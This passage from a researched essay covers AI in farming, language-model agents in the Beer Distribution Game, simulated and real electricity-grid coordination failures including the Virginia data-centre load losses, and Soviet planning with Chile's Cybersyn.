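Precise treatment can also make farming less harmful. In the Arkansas trials, See & Spray at its highest sensitivity used less herbicide than broadcast spraying, cost less and did not leave a significantly worse weed problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency has proposed targeted spraying as one way to protect endangered species from herbicides, and Avent and colleagues calculate that savings of this size would count towards the agency's requirements. However, the trials measured the area sprayed, not how much herbicide reached streams or wildlife.

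The evidence on small farms is more mixed. In strip trials on commercial soybean fields in Pennsylvania in 2025, a targeted sprayer treated only about 10 per cent of the area. Fields in that state are often 14 or 15 acres, so small fields don't rule out large savings. But the trial fields had received an effective residual herbicide, and the researchers had set the sprayer to its lowest sensitivity. It hit 83 per cent of the weeds, compared with 97 per cent for broadcast spraying. Most of the weeds it missed stayed only a few inches tall but still produced some seed.

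Small farms also don't have to buy the machine. A contractor can spread the cost over many customers, and Deere offers contractors as well as farmers its savings guarantee, under which they pay the fee only when the machine saves herbicide. Neither arrangement helps much with the smallholders in poorer countries, the group Galaz and colleagues worry about most. Many of them cannot afford even simpler technology. Advice by phone might reach more of them. MarketBeat reports that Deere's new AI assistant, JD, had more than 6,000 users in 76 countries in its first full week. But JD answers questions from the records of a grower's fields and machines, and the poorest farmers are the least likely to have such records.

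## AI agents ordering stock in a simulated supply chain

Companies in a supply chain affect one another directly, because each company's orders are the demand its supplier faces. In the 1950s Jay Forrester of MIT developed a classroom exercise, the Beer Distribution Game, to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric. The game has become the standard demonstration of the bullwhip effect, the growth of swings in orders along a supply chain. Researchers now use it to test whether language-model agents can run a supply chain.

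### Rules of the game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes the usual version of the game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship what their customers have ordered. Their only decision is how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain or, for the factory, how many to brew. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

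The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each store and four moving along the chain every week. From week 5 on, the public buys eight cases a week, and this change is the only disturbance to the chain.

Suppose every player orders as many cases as the customer has just asked for, plus half of any gap between the stock and a target of 12. In week 5 the retailer has 12 cases, receives 4 and sells 8, which leaves 8. That is 4 short of the target, so the retailer orders 8 + 2 = 10. The wholesaler sees this order in week 6, ships the 10 cases, is left with 6, and orders 10 + 3 = 13. Carrying on in the same way, and rounding half cases up, gives these orders:

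| Week | Public buys | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 26 | 31 | 25 |

By week 8 the distributor is ordering nearly four times what the public drinks. The retailer's mistake is the easiest to see, because it orders 13 cases when it needs only 8 to match a week's sales. It has only 2 cases left, but the 26 it ordered in weeks 6 and 7 are still on their way, enough to cover the next two weeks of sales (16 cases) and bring its stock back to 12. All this beer eventually arrives, the stores fill up, and orders collapse.

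People play in much the same way. Sterman fitted the following rule to the decisions of 44 players, most of them students and executives:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × cases on order)

Here the target allows for cases on order as well as stock, α is the share of the gap a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of outstanding orders the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34, and only five players had a value above two-thirds. Sterman compares the players to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. In the 11 games he analysed, retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases, and factories' at 32. The teams spent an average of $2,028, although the same kind of rule with well-chosen settings would have cost $204.

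Afterwards, most players blamed customers. When asked to sketch what customers had bought, they drew demand that rose steeply and then fell. Better forecasts would not have solved the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) found that the bullwhip effect persists even when every player knows the distribution of customer demand.

### Language models in all four roles

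In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents. Each week an agent receives a short text with its stock, its backlog and the latest order from its customer, and replies with a quantity to order. The four agents in a game all use the same model. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates, who had played in 12 teams.

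Older models did badly. In games of 20 weeks, GPT-4o mini cost more than twice the student average and Llama 3.3 70B nearly four times. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, failed to state their order in the required format more than a quarter of the time. Models that reason in steps before they answer did much better, and GPT-5 mini beat the student average by a third without any special help. Long and colleagues observed that these newer models often used an order-up-to policy, a textbook rule that does count the beer on its way:

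order = target − (stock + cases on order − backlog), or zero if this is negative

The first results put the largest saving at 67 per cent. By May 2026 the team had raised this to 80 per cent, with a small Qwen model, a spending limit and a feed of current customer demand. That set-up cost 652 on average, against 3,207 for the students. (The team's discussion calls the model Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B.)

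A few disastrous games raised the student average, which makes the agents look better than they were. The median undergraduate team spent 1,735. The best AI set-up spent 62 per cent less than that, but GPT-5 mini without help spent more, at 2,142. The best student team spent about 696. The researchers excluded one team, which spent 208,920, as an anomaly. Including it would have raised the student average above 20,000.

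To see how consistent the agents were, the team ran each model through the same 25-week game 30 times:

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

The researchers describe the variation as 26 to 45 per cent of the mean, but that range leaves out their own figure for Llama. A company that chose GPT-5 mini for its average cost could pay more than twice that amount.

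### Swings that the agents create themselves

The 30 games had the same customers, rules and instructions. They differed only because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The team found that the chain amplifies these differences, and calls this the agent bullwhip. It occurs when

Var(q_k,t) ÷ Var(q_k−1,t) > 1

where q_k,t is the order that company k places in week t, company k − 1 is its customer, and the variance is taken across repeated games. The ordinary bullwhip effect compares how much orders vary from week to week within one game. The agent bullwhip compares how much the order for a given week varies from one game to the next.

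With Qwen, the retailer's order in week 15 was nearly the same in every game, while the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely. Each company's orders also varied more between games as the weeks passed. An odd order in week 3 changes the agent's stock and backlog in week 6, which leads to another odd order.

In general, both customers and agents make orders vary. The law of total variance separates the two:

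Var(q) = Var_D(E[q | D]) + E_D[Var(q | D)]

D stands for the pattern of customer demand. The first term measures how much the average order changes from one pattern to another, and the second measures how much orders still vary when the pattern is fixed. For example, a factory might be equally likely to brew 6 or 10 cases when the market is quiet, and equally likely to brew 12 or 20 when it is busy. The averages are 8 and 16, so if quiet and busy markets are equally likely, demand contributes a variance of 16. The variance is 4 within the quiet market and 16 within the busy one, so the agents contribute the average of these, 10, and the total is 26.

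The researchers then held demand at four cases every week in every game, which removes the first term. The agents' orders still varied widely towards the factory end of the chain, even without any disturbance. Sterman's players had wrongly blamed the public for their swings, but demand in their game did jump once.

A simplified mathematical model explains the growth. In it, each company uses the order-up-to rule and adjusts its target as its forecast changes. From one company to the next, the variance that comes from customers grows on average by a factor of at least

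Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that the target covers and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 4 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 1.97, so variance grows at least 15-fold by the fourth company. Even a sensible rule therefore produces some bullwhip. Now suppose each agent's target also wobbles at random with a variance of 1. That adds a variance of 2 to the retailer's orders and at least 29 to the factory's.

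A company can reduce the first kind of swing by updating its forecast more slowly. As λ approaches zero, Γ approaches 1 and customer demand passes up the chain almost unamplified. But the agents' own randomness still accumulates, from 2 at the retailer to 8 at the factory. The usual remedies for the bullwhip effect, such as smoother forecasts, therefore leave part of this new problem in place.

### Why voting did not help

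A common remedy for random errors is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The team tried this with 10 samples for every order and then with 100. Costly outliers remained, and the games varied about as much as before. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

The researchers conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects beer already on its way, and a vote among a hundred samples of the same poor reasoning is no better than a single sample. This explains the high costs better than the variation between games. A bad rule applied the same way every week would have produced 30 identical games, so some randomness must have survived the vote. Perhaps the answers were spread over many quantities, with none clearly the most common, and the chain amplified the remaining randomness.

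### Spending limits and shared information

Several simpler changes worked better, though not for every model. These are the average costs in the 20-week game:

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 7,093 | 2,142 | 2,080 | 728 |
| Spending limit | 4,351 | 1,608 | 1,235 | 708 |
| Current customer demand | 4,383 | 1,765 | 1,559 | 678 |
| Reworded objective | 3,956 | 2,620 | 1,758 | 1,236 |
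| Spending limit and current demand | – | 1,596 | 1,063 | 652 |

The spending limit stops an agent from placing huge panic orders. The resulting cost reductions ranged from 3 per cent for Qwen to 41 per cent for Llama. The limit can affect reliability more than average cost. Over 25 weeks, it lowered Qwen's mean cost by 22 per cent and its highest cost by 45 per cent, and reduced the variation from 26 to 12 per cent of the mean.

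However, the researchers set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which a real company learns only after the year ends. A company that based its limit on last year's sales could block orders it needed if customer demand surged.

Telling every agent what the public had bought that week cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand fluctuated cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 per cent, but the stronger models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Data on stock levels and on beer in transit helped little and often made the swings larger. Among human players, by contrast, sharing stock levels reduces the bullwhip effect but does not eliminate it, according to the summary of Croson and Donohue's work in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

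The researchers also tried telling the agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs. Costs fell by 44 per cent for GPT-4o mini but rose by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for Qwen, although the researchers call the effect on stronger models negligible. Because the effect differs between models, a company that upgrades its model would have to test its instructions and data feeds again.

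### Training the agents together

Training the model with reinforcement learning was the most effective remedy. The model plays a batch of games, and the costs that follow each decision are added up. A decision becomes more likely if those costs are lower than for the same company's decisions in the same week of the other games, and less likely otherwise. The researchers trained the model on randomly generated demand, then tested it on the standard game. Qwen's mean cost over 25 weeks fell from 1,585 to 952, the variation in its cost from 26 to 13 per cent, and its highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. Adding the spending limit brought only a small further gain.

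Training worked only when the four roles learned together. In another version, the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs, and the chain performed worse than one with no training.

The researchers interpret this as a failure of local objectives, and an order that costs the retailer little can leave its supplier with a costly backlog. But the successful version also scored each decision on the same company's later costs. The team tried scoring decisions on the cost of the whole chain and got worse results. The main difference was that the successful version used a single model that learned from the experience of all four roles. When four models learn separately, each keeps changing the conditions in which the others learn, so distribution shift may partly explain the failure.

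In either case, joint training needs cost records from every company in the chain. A single owner could provide them, but independent firms may not want to show their costs to the suppliers that set the prices they pay. Each firm can easily train its own agent on its own records, but training the agents separately made matters worse.

### From the game to real orders

The Beer Game leaves out most of what makes purchasing difficult. It has one product, one supplier for each company, no prices and a factory with unlimited capacity. Teachers have used it for nearly 70 years, so its rules and its famous jump in demand may have been in the models' training data. The agents' opponents were undergraduates, not professional buyers, although the researchers write of exceeding human experts.

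The three models in the 30-game trial date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, but this is not guaranteed. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had an agent run only the retailer, while fixed formulas ran the other three companies, and raised demand from 100 to 400 units. They compared seven ways of organising the agent's reasoning. In five of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had higher costs than the older DeepSeek-V3. With step-by-step reasoning, for example, the cost was about 25,400 for V3 and 46,700 for V4-Pro. Five of V4-Pro's seven results were the same to three digits, so it may have repeated one poor ordering pattern.

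The bullwhip effect also occurs outside simulations. Sterman found that in American industry from 1947 to 1987, the output of consumer goods typically differed from its trend by about 6 per cent, and the output of raw materials by 10 per cent. There seem to be no comparable measurements for real companies whose language-model agents order from one another. Older planning software has caused expensive mistakes. In 2001, Nike blamed a new demand-planning system for leaving it with too many of some shoes and too few of others, which cost it about $100 million in sales. But that failure happened inside one company, so it is weak evidence of how the systems of several companies would interact.

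Companies can also avoid much of the randomness by not asking a language model to choose every order. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports scores on 1,320 stock-control problems for three models, each used in several ways. All three did best when they revised a standard formula's recommendation. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.54 this way and 0.49 when it chose the orders itself, but the difference for GPT-5 mini was tiny.

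A language model can also write the formula. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a rule for a single store that loses a sale whenever it runs out:

order = the smaller of q̄ and T − m − γ√v, or zero if the result is negative

T is the target, m is the stock the store expects to have when the order arrives, v is the variance of that estimate, γ is a weight for uncertainty, and q̄ is the largest order allowed. If T is 30, m is 12, v is 9 and γ is −1, the rule gives an order of 21 cases, which a cap of 20 reduces to 20. The same stock figures always produce the same order, so a chain of such rules would have no agent bullwhip. It could still have the ordinary bullwhip effect, because each store would still treat its customer's orders as demand.

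## Electricity grids with many AI-assisted operators

An electricity grid stores very little of what it delivers, unlike the stores in the Beer Game, which could hold spare cases for weeks. Generation therefore has to match consumption from second to second. When a large customer suddenly disconnects, the generators speed up slightly and the frequency of the alternating current rises. When a power station fails, the frequency falls. American grids aim for 60 hertz (cycles a second). If the frequency moves too far from its target, protective equipment automatically disconnects power stations or customers, which can worsen the imbalance.

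### Mostly advice, little control

Most of the AI on grids in late 2026 makes forecasts, checks documents or advises staff. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators use it to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict changes in supply and demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time.

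AI also helps to plan new connections. PJM uses Google's HyperQ tool to review applications from companies that want to connect power stations, for example to check that a developer has the right to use the site. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the utility Duke Energy uses AI for parts of the same work. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT is working with MIT to develop machine learning for connection planning.

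*AI for the Grid* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their equipment, including maintenance. Only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand, and operators preferred to keep it in an advisory role. That had not changed much a year later. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of the US grid operator PJM, sees a major role for AI in forecasting, maintenance and training, but writes that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

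Software has more freedom at the edges of the grid. Power companies increasingly use AI to bid into electricity markets, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), and those bids help determine which power stations run. "Virtual power plants", which coordinate thousands of home batteries, electric cars and thermostats, could meet 10 to 20 per cent of peak demand by 2030, according to a US government projection cited by CSIS. The first closed-loop optimisers to operate on the grid in large numbers may therefore belong to many separate companies, each with its own objective.

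### A cold week in Europe

RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how three AI applications would affect a grid under strain. It modelled one very cold week in Europe, where it had found the best data.

The first application, load reduction, adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to use less energy, much as the controllers in the Trane buildings did. It more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. The second, load shifting, moves consumption to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until the evening. It improved reserves and smoothed sharp changes in demand but had little effect on prices. The third, automatic control of wind turbines, saved almost nothing.

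A modest cut in demand can double a grid's reserve because the reserve is the small difference between two large numbers, capacity and demand. If power stations can supply 100 gigawatts and customers want 95, the reserve is 5. Cutting demand by 6 per cent, to 89.3 gigawatts, raises the reserve to 10.7. Load shifting leaves total consumption about the same, and in severe cold, demand may stay high around the clock, leaving few cheap hours to shift it to.

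The 10 per cent figure applies only to that week, when power was scarce and each unit saved was worth more than usual. It also depends on whether heating systems keep saving energy in extreme cold, since the cooling savings in the Trane trials shrank under heavy loads.

### Generators and buyers in a simulated grid

The model of the cold week left out how AI-assisted companies might affect one another. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied these effects with a simulated grid in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They adapted a game that Wang, Du and colleagues published in 2020.

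The game has two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy on behalf of many consumers, decide how much to use. Their payoffs are

generator: u_i = −(α_i·P_i² + β_i·P_i) − λ·|M|

aggregator: u_i = U_i(P_i) − λ·|M|

where P_i is the power that operator i produces or uses. The bracket is the cost of generation, with α_i and β_i setting how fast it rises, and U_i is the benefit an aggregator gets from its consumption. M is the mismatch between supply and demand across the whole grid, allowing for losses in the lines, and λ is a penalty large enough that no operator can ignore it.

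The researchers scored the grid by adding up the aggregators' benefits and subtracting the generators' costs and a single mismatch penalty. Each operator's payoff includes the full penalty, so if only one operator changes its action, its payoff and the grid's score change by the same amount. Selfish operators therefore already have a reason to keep this grid balanced, which makes it an easier test than a supply chain where one firm's saving creates a backlog for another.

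At every step the program cuts some operators off from the communication network at random. Then it picks one operator to act. An operator that is offline repeats its last action. Otherwise it calculates the payoff of each available action, assuming that everyone else stays put, and chooses at random with the probabilities

Pr(a) = exp(T·u_i(a)) ÷ Σ exp(T·u_i(a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ on its menu. This is the softmax rule. Better actions are more likely, and a higher T makes the best one more likely still.

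Suppose T is 0.5 and an operator has three options, with payoffs of −10, −12 and −20. The operator picks them about 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent of the time. If there are 20 options with a payoff of −20 instead of one, each remains unlikely, but the chance of picking one of them rises to 9 per cent. Doubling T to 1 reduces that chance to less than one in a thousand.

### Four advantages for AI

Tapia and colleagues gave some operators AI, which they represented as one of four advantages over the rest:

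- Wider choice: an AI operator considers every possible action, while the others consider only actions close to their current one.
- Speed: the program picks AI operators to act more often.
- Reliability: AI operators are half as likely to lose their connection.
- Better selection: AI operators have a higher T, so they choose the best option more often.

The researchers tested AI assisting one, three, six, ten and twelve operators of each kind, and assisting six generators only or six aggregators only. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

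Speed, reliability and better selection caused no trouble at any level of adoption. The score rose fairly quickly and settled. With wider choice, the outcome depended on how many operators had it:

| AI operators with the full menu | Typical result |
|---|---|
| One of each kind | Slow rise to about −15,000 |
| Three of each kind | Faster rise to about −16,000, fairly stable |
| Six, ten or twelve of each kind | Very fast rise, after which more and more runs fell towards −4.5 million |
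| None: AI operators also limited to small moves | Steady rise to about −970,000 |

In the researchers' version of the original game, where every operator has the full menu of moves, no run that reached −4.5 million recovered. Limiting the AI operators to small moves avoided that collapse and closed almost four-fifths of the gap between the poor state and the best one. But the grid still did much worse than one where a few operators had the full menu and the rest moved cautiously. The researchers suggest that a somewhat looser limit might do better.

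### How one mistake becomes permanent

Operators can get stuck in such a poor state even when their interests agree with the grid's. An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen under these payoffs. One generator supplies one aggregator with 20 megawatts (MW). Generating P megawatts costs 0.1 × P², so 20 MW costs 40, and the penalty is 50 for each megawatt of mismatch.

The aggregator then draws an unlikely action from its wide range of options and jumps to 80 MW. This creates a mismatch of 60 MW and a penalty of 3,000. If the aggregator acts next, it will probably return to 20 MW, and the mistake will do little harm. But if the generator acts next, its best reply is to raise its output to 80 MW. That increases its cost from 40 to 640, which is still far less than the 3,000 penalty.

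The grid is now balanced, and neither side has a reason to change alone. The generator would save about 16 by producing one megawatt less, but it would pay a penalty of 50. The aggregator would pay the same penalty for using one megawatt less. If the extra power is worth only 100 to consumers, the two are together 500 worse off than before. They could recover that by both returning to 20 MW at the same time, but only one of them may act at each step. If the aggregator had been able to change its use by only 5 MW, the generator's cost would have risen by just 22.5.

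Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own action. The price of anarchy measures how much worse players do when each pursues its own interest than when they coordinate perfectly. Theorists often state it as a ratio, but Tapia and colleagues use the difference, which is 500 in the example. They suggest that the state at −4.5 million may be their game's Nash equilibrium. If so, the price of anarchy would be about 4.5 million, since the best runs came close to zero.

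### How far to trust the simulation

The collapse happens only if the AI operators see every option, know exactly what each is worth and still occasionally pick a terrible one. Conventional grid software picks the option with the best score rather than choosing by chance. Language-model agents are less predictable, as the differences between repeated Beer Games showed, so the simulation may describe them better. In the softmax example, a higher T almost eliminated bad choices, and a real AI system might well consider many options and also choose carefully among them. The researchers tested these advantages one at a time, so their results do not show whether a grid full of operators that combine them would be stable.

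In the model, operators without AI correctly calculate the value of nearby actions, but they cannot move far enough to offset a large error. Their own mistakes are small for the same reason, which is why the researchers think these operators steady the grid. RAND's summary for general readers instead attributes the result to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the AI operators' unexpected moves, although the model includes no such confusion.

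The baseline is also uncertain, because Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of Wang and colleagues. Both teams found a stable state far below zero, but only the RAND team also found a much better one near zero. Differences in the starting conditions or settings could explain this, in which case the fall from the better state also depends on those differences.

It is also unclear how many AI operators are too many. According to the text, six AI operators of each kind gave fast and fairly stable results, but the graph it refers to is labelled three. Elsewhere the text lists the graph labelled six among the unstable cases. The tipping point could therefore lie between three and six or between six and ten, which matters to anyone using the finding to set a limit on adoption.

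The game has no power lines that can overload, so it cannot produce a cascading failure. A low score means wasted money or a poor balance, not a blackout. The researchers call the work exploratory and expect that other decision rules might avoid the problem. Real grids also have a control room that can order many generators to change their output at once, and the researchers say this might be able to move the simulated grid out of its poor state.

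For real grids, they recommend human oversight, limits on the actions AI can take, and keeping AI in positions where a mistake would do little damage. The simulation does support limits on large moves, though the case for them would be much the same if the erratic operators were human.

### Sixty data centres and the same three dips

In the simulation only one operator acts at a time, but on a real grid thousands of devices can act within the same second. If they follow the same rule, they can cause trouble without anyone making a mistake. This happened on 10 July 2024 in northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025).

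At about 7 pm a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a high-voltage line. Protective equipment switched the line off within a twentieth of a second, as it should. Many line faults clear by themselves, so automatic switches then tried to reconnect the line, three times from each end. But this fault was permanent, and together the first failure and the reconnection attempts caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one briefly cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

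The data centres had their own automatic rules. When the voltage dips, batteries or flywheels immediately keep the servers running, and many sites return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites also count the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, they switch to backup power until a person reconnects them. In Virginia, the first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours.

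The lost demand totalled about 1,500 MW. All of it came from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and staff had to bring the voltage back down. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level. However, planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not of so many customers. NERC warns that customers who all reconnect at once could cause a second disturbance.

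NERC traces this event to ordinary protection settings, not AI. Each device counts to three, without using a learned model or making predictions. The case is relevant because AI controllers that share a design could also respond in unison.

In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Each site sensibly protected its servers, since running on batteries for a while does almost no harm and a crash does a great deal. The trouble came from repeating the same designs across sites, and from a counting rule that nobody had coordinated with the line's automatic switches.

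According to POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025*, the event involved 60 data centres averaging 25 MW each, or 1,500 MW in total. Sites that share a rule disconnect together. If each site has a 10 per cent chance of disconnecting when a line fails, independent sites would hardly ever remove more than 350 MW of demand at once, but sites with a single rule would remove the full 1,500 MW in one line failure out of ten.

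### A larger repeat in 2026

The problem has grown along with the data centres. A similar event in February 2025 removed at least another 1,500 MW of demand. On 22 July 2026 a line in northern Virginia failed again, and PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, the largest such loss in its history. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published by PJM Inside Lines, gives preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion.

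This time the data centres disconnected in two waves. The first, of 2,970 MW, took so much demand off the lines that the voltage rose. The high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect, which makes this a small cascading failure. The two waves add up to slightly more than the overall fall in demand.

PJM's control room ordered generators to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the standards allow 30. In the RAND simulation, there was nobody to give generators such an order. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that in November PJM asked federal regulators to approve rules on how large computing sites should stay connected through brief disturbances.

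Wind and solar farms had the same problem earlier. Their electronics also tended to disconnect during minor disturbances, and ten major events on North American grids since 2016 have taken a total of more than 15,000 MW of generation offline. Grid engineers have therefore faced the danger of identical settings twice in a decade, and AI was not involved either time.

Load-shifting software could become a third case. If one company's app delays 200,000 washing machines until electricity gets cheaper at 9 pm, and each draws 2 kilowatts while it heats its water, demand jumps by 400 MW. A company that anticipates this can easily reduce the peak by spreading the starts evenly over two hours. If each machine heats for 20 minutes, together they draw only about 67 MW at any moment. Separate companies that all respond to the same price would have to coordinate to get the same result, or the grid operator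 would have to send them different signals.

### Blackouts so far

No blackout appears to have been attributed to AI. POWER's review sorts 15 major blackouts of 2025 into seven types of cause, including extreme weather, broken equipment and faulty protection systems, and AI is not one of them.

Conventional automation contributed to some blackouts. In Chile, a communication fault during routine troubleshooting led protective devices to switch off a line that was working normally. The grid split in two, and 98 per cent of the population lost power. In Cuba, a false reading of overheated steam shut down the country's largest generating unit, and the national grid collapsed. A learned controller that acted on the same faulty signals could have made the same mistakes.

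AI's absence from the list is only mildly reassuring, because so few grid operators let AI control anything directly. Its indirect effects would also be hard to spot. If a learned model underestimates demand on a freezing night and the operator schedules too few power stations, investigators may record the cause as extreme weather or a shortage of generation.

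## Soviet planning and Chile's Project Cybersyn

Power companies, factories and farms mostly decide for themselves what to produce, and market prices link their decisions. The Soviet Union tried to coordinate production through a national plan instead. Every year a state committee, Gosplan, set output for the main industries and decided who would receive the goods. On a far smaller scale, Chile's socialist government tried between 1971 and 1973 to steer its newly nationalised firms with one computer and a network of telex machines. Neither country had machine learning, but their planners had to decide which figures to trust and what to maximise, as an AI planner would.

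### Two products and a shadow price

In 1938 a plywood trust in Leningrad asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide its wood among its machines. He published his answer, an early form of linear programming, the next year. Linear programming finds the highest value of a weighted sum when every constraint is a limit on another weighted sum.

In an invented example, a workshop has 100 sheets of plywood and 80 machine hours a week. A table takes two sheets and one hour, and a bench takes one sheet and one hour. The planners value a table at 50 points and a bench at 30. If the workshop makes x tables and y benches, the problem is to maximise

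50x + 30y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 and x + y ≤ 80

where neither x nor y can be negative. A best plan always lies at a corner of the permitted region, where two limits meet. Apart from making nothing, there are three corners:

| Tables | Benches | Plywood used | Hours used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 2,800 |

So the workshop should make 20 tables and 60 benches. With one more sheet of plywood, it could make 21 tables and 59 benches, worth 2,820 points. The gain of 20 points is the plywood's shadow price, which is the amount that one more unit of a resource adds to the best achievable value. The shadow price of a machine hour is 10 points.

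Planners can use these prices to judge a new product without solving the whole problem again. A shelf that needs one sheet and two hours would use resources worth 40 points, so it is worth making only if planners value it at more than 40. But the prices hold only near the current plan. Once the workshop has 160 sheets, machine time is the only bottleneck and another sheet is worth nothing.

### Balancing steel against coal

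Gosplan mostly relied on a cruder method, material balances. For each important good, its staff listed expected supply on one side and planned uses on the other, then adjusted the figures until the two sides matched. By the late Soviet period, Gosplan was drawing up about 2,000 of these balances and leaving finer detail to ministries and supply agencies.

The trouble is that correcting one balance upsets others. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for mining equipment. Gosplan finds that it is 100 tonnes of steel short. Making 100 tonnes takes 50 tonnes of coal, which takes 5 more tonnes of steel, which takes 2.5 more tonnes of coal, and so on. The mills actually have to make about 105.3 tonnes. A formula by the economist Wassily Leontief gives the answer in one step:

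x = (I − A)⁻¹·d

Here d lists what final users want, A is the table of inputs that each product needs, I is the identity matrix and x lists the total output required. Planners working by hand could follow only a few rounds of corrections. The economist John Michael Montias described in 1959 how they often closed the remaining gap by assuming that factories would use less material, or by cutting supplies to low-priority industries.

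Computers could do the arithmetic, but only with good data. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post on Soviet mathematical planning, mentions a researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data. Kantorovich also thought Leontief's tables were too coarse for planning, because each entry lumped together large parts of the economy.

### The network that Glushkov did not get

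In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network for economic management. A centre in Moscow would connect to about 200 regional centres and some 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. In 1970 the Soviet leadership refused to fund the full network. Ministries built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

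In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters argues that the Soviet Union failed to build a national computer network more because its ministries were rivals than because it lacked the technology. A common network would have shifted control over budgets and information from some officials to others. Since nobody built the network, its failure is evidence about Soviet politics but doesn't show whether the planning would have worked.

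### Heavy chandeliers and missing cotton

Soviet managers could earn bonuses and promotion by meeting their output targets, and they supplied much of the information that Gosplan used to set those targets. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers and other emigrants, who described hiding spare capacity to get an easier target. Exceeding a target by a lot was unwise, because planners tended to raise it the next year.

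Several other cases are well documented:

- In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained publicly that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured their output in tonnes.
- That same year the party leader in Ryazan promised to triple the region's meat deliveries. Officials had dairy cows and breeding stock slaughtered and bought meat from other regions. Deliveries collapsed in 1960.
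- In the 1980s investigators found that officials in Uzbekistan had reported several million tonnes of cotton that did not exist.

In the usual story of the giant nail, a factory with a target in tonnes makes one enormous nail. The best-known source is a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, and no such factory seems to be on record. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) gives another hypothetical case, in which a manager would rather make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 good ones. The review discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's partly fictional book about Soviet planning, and notes that the book treats allocating goods as a bigger problem than gaming targets.

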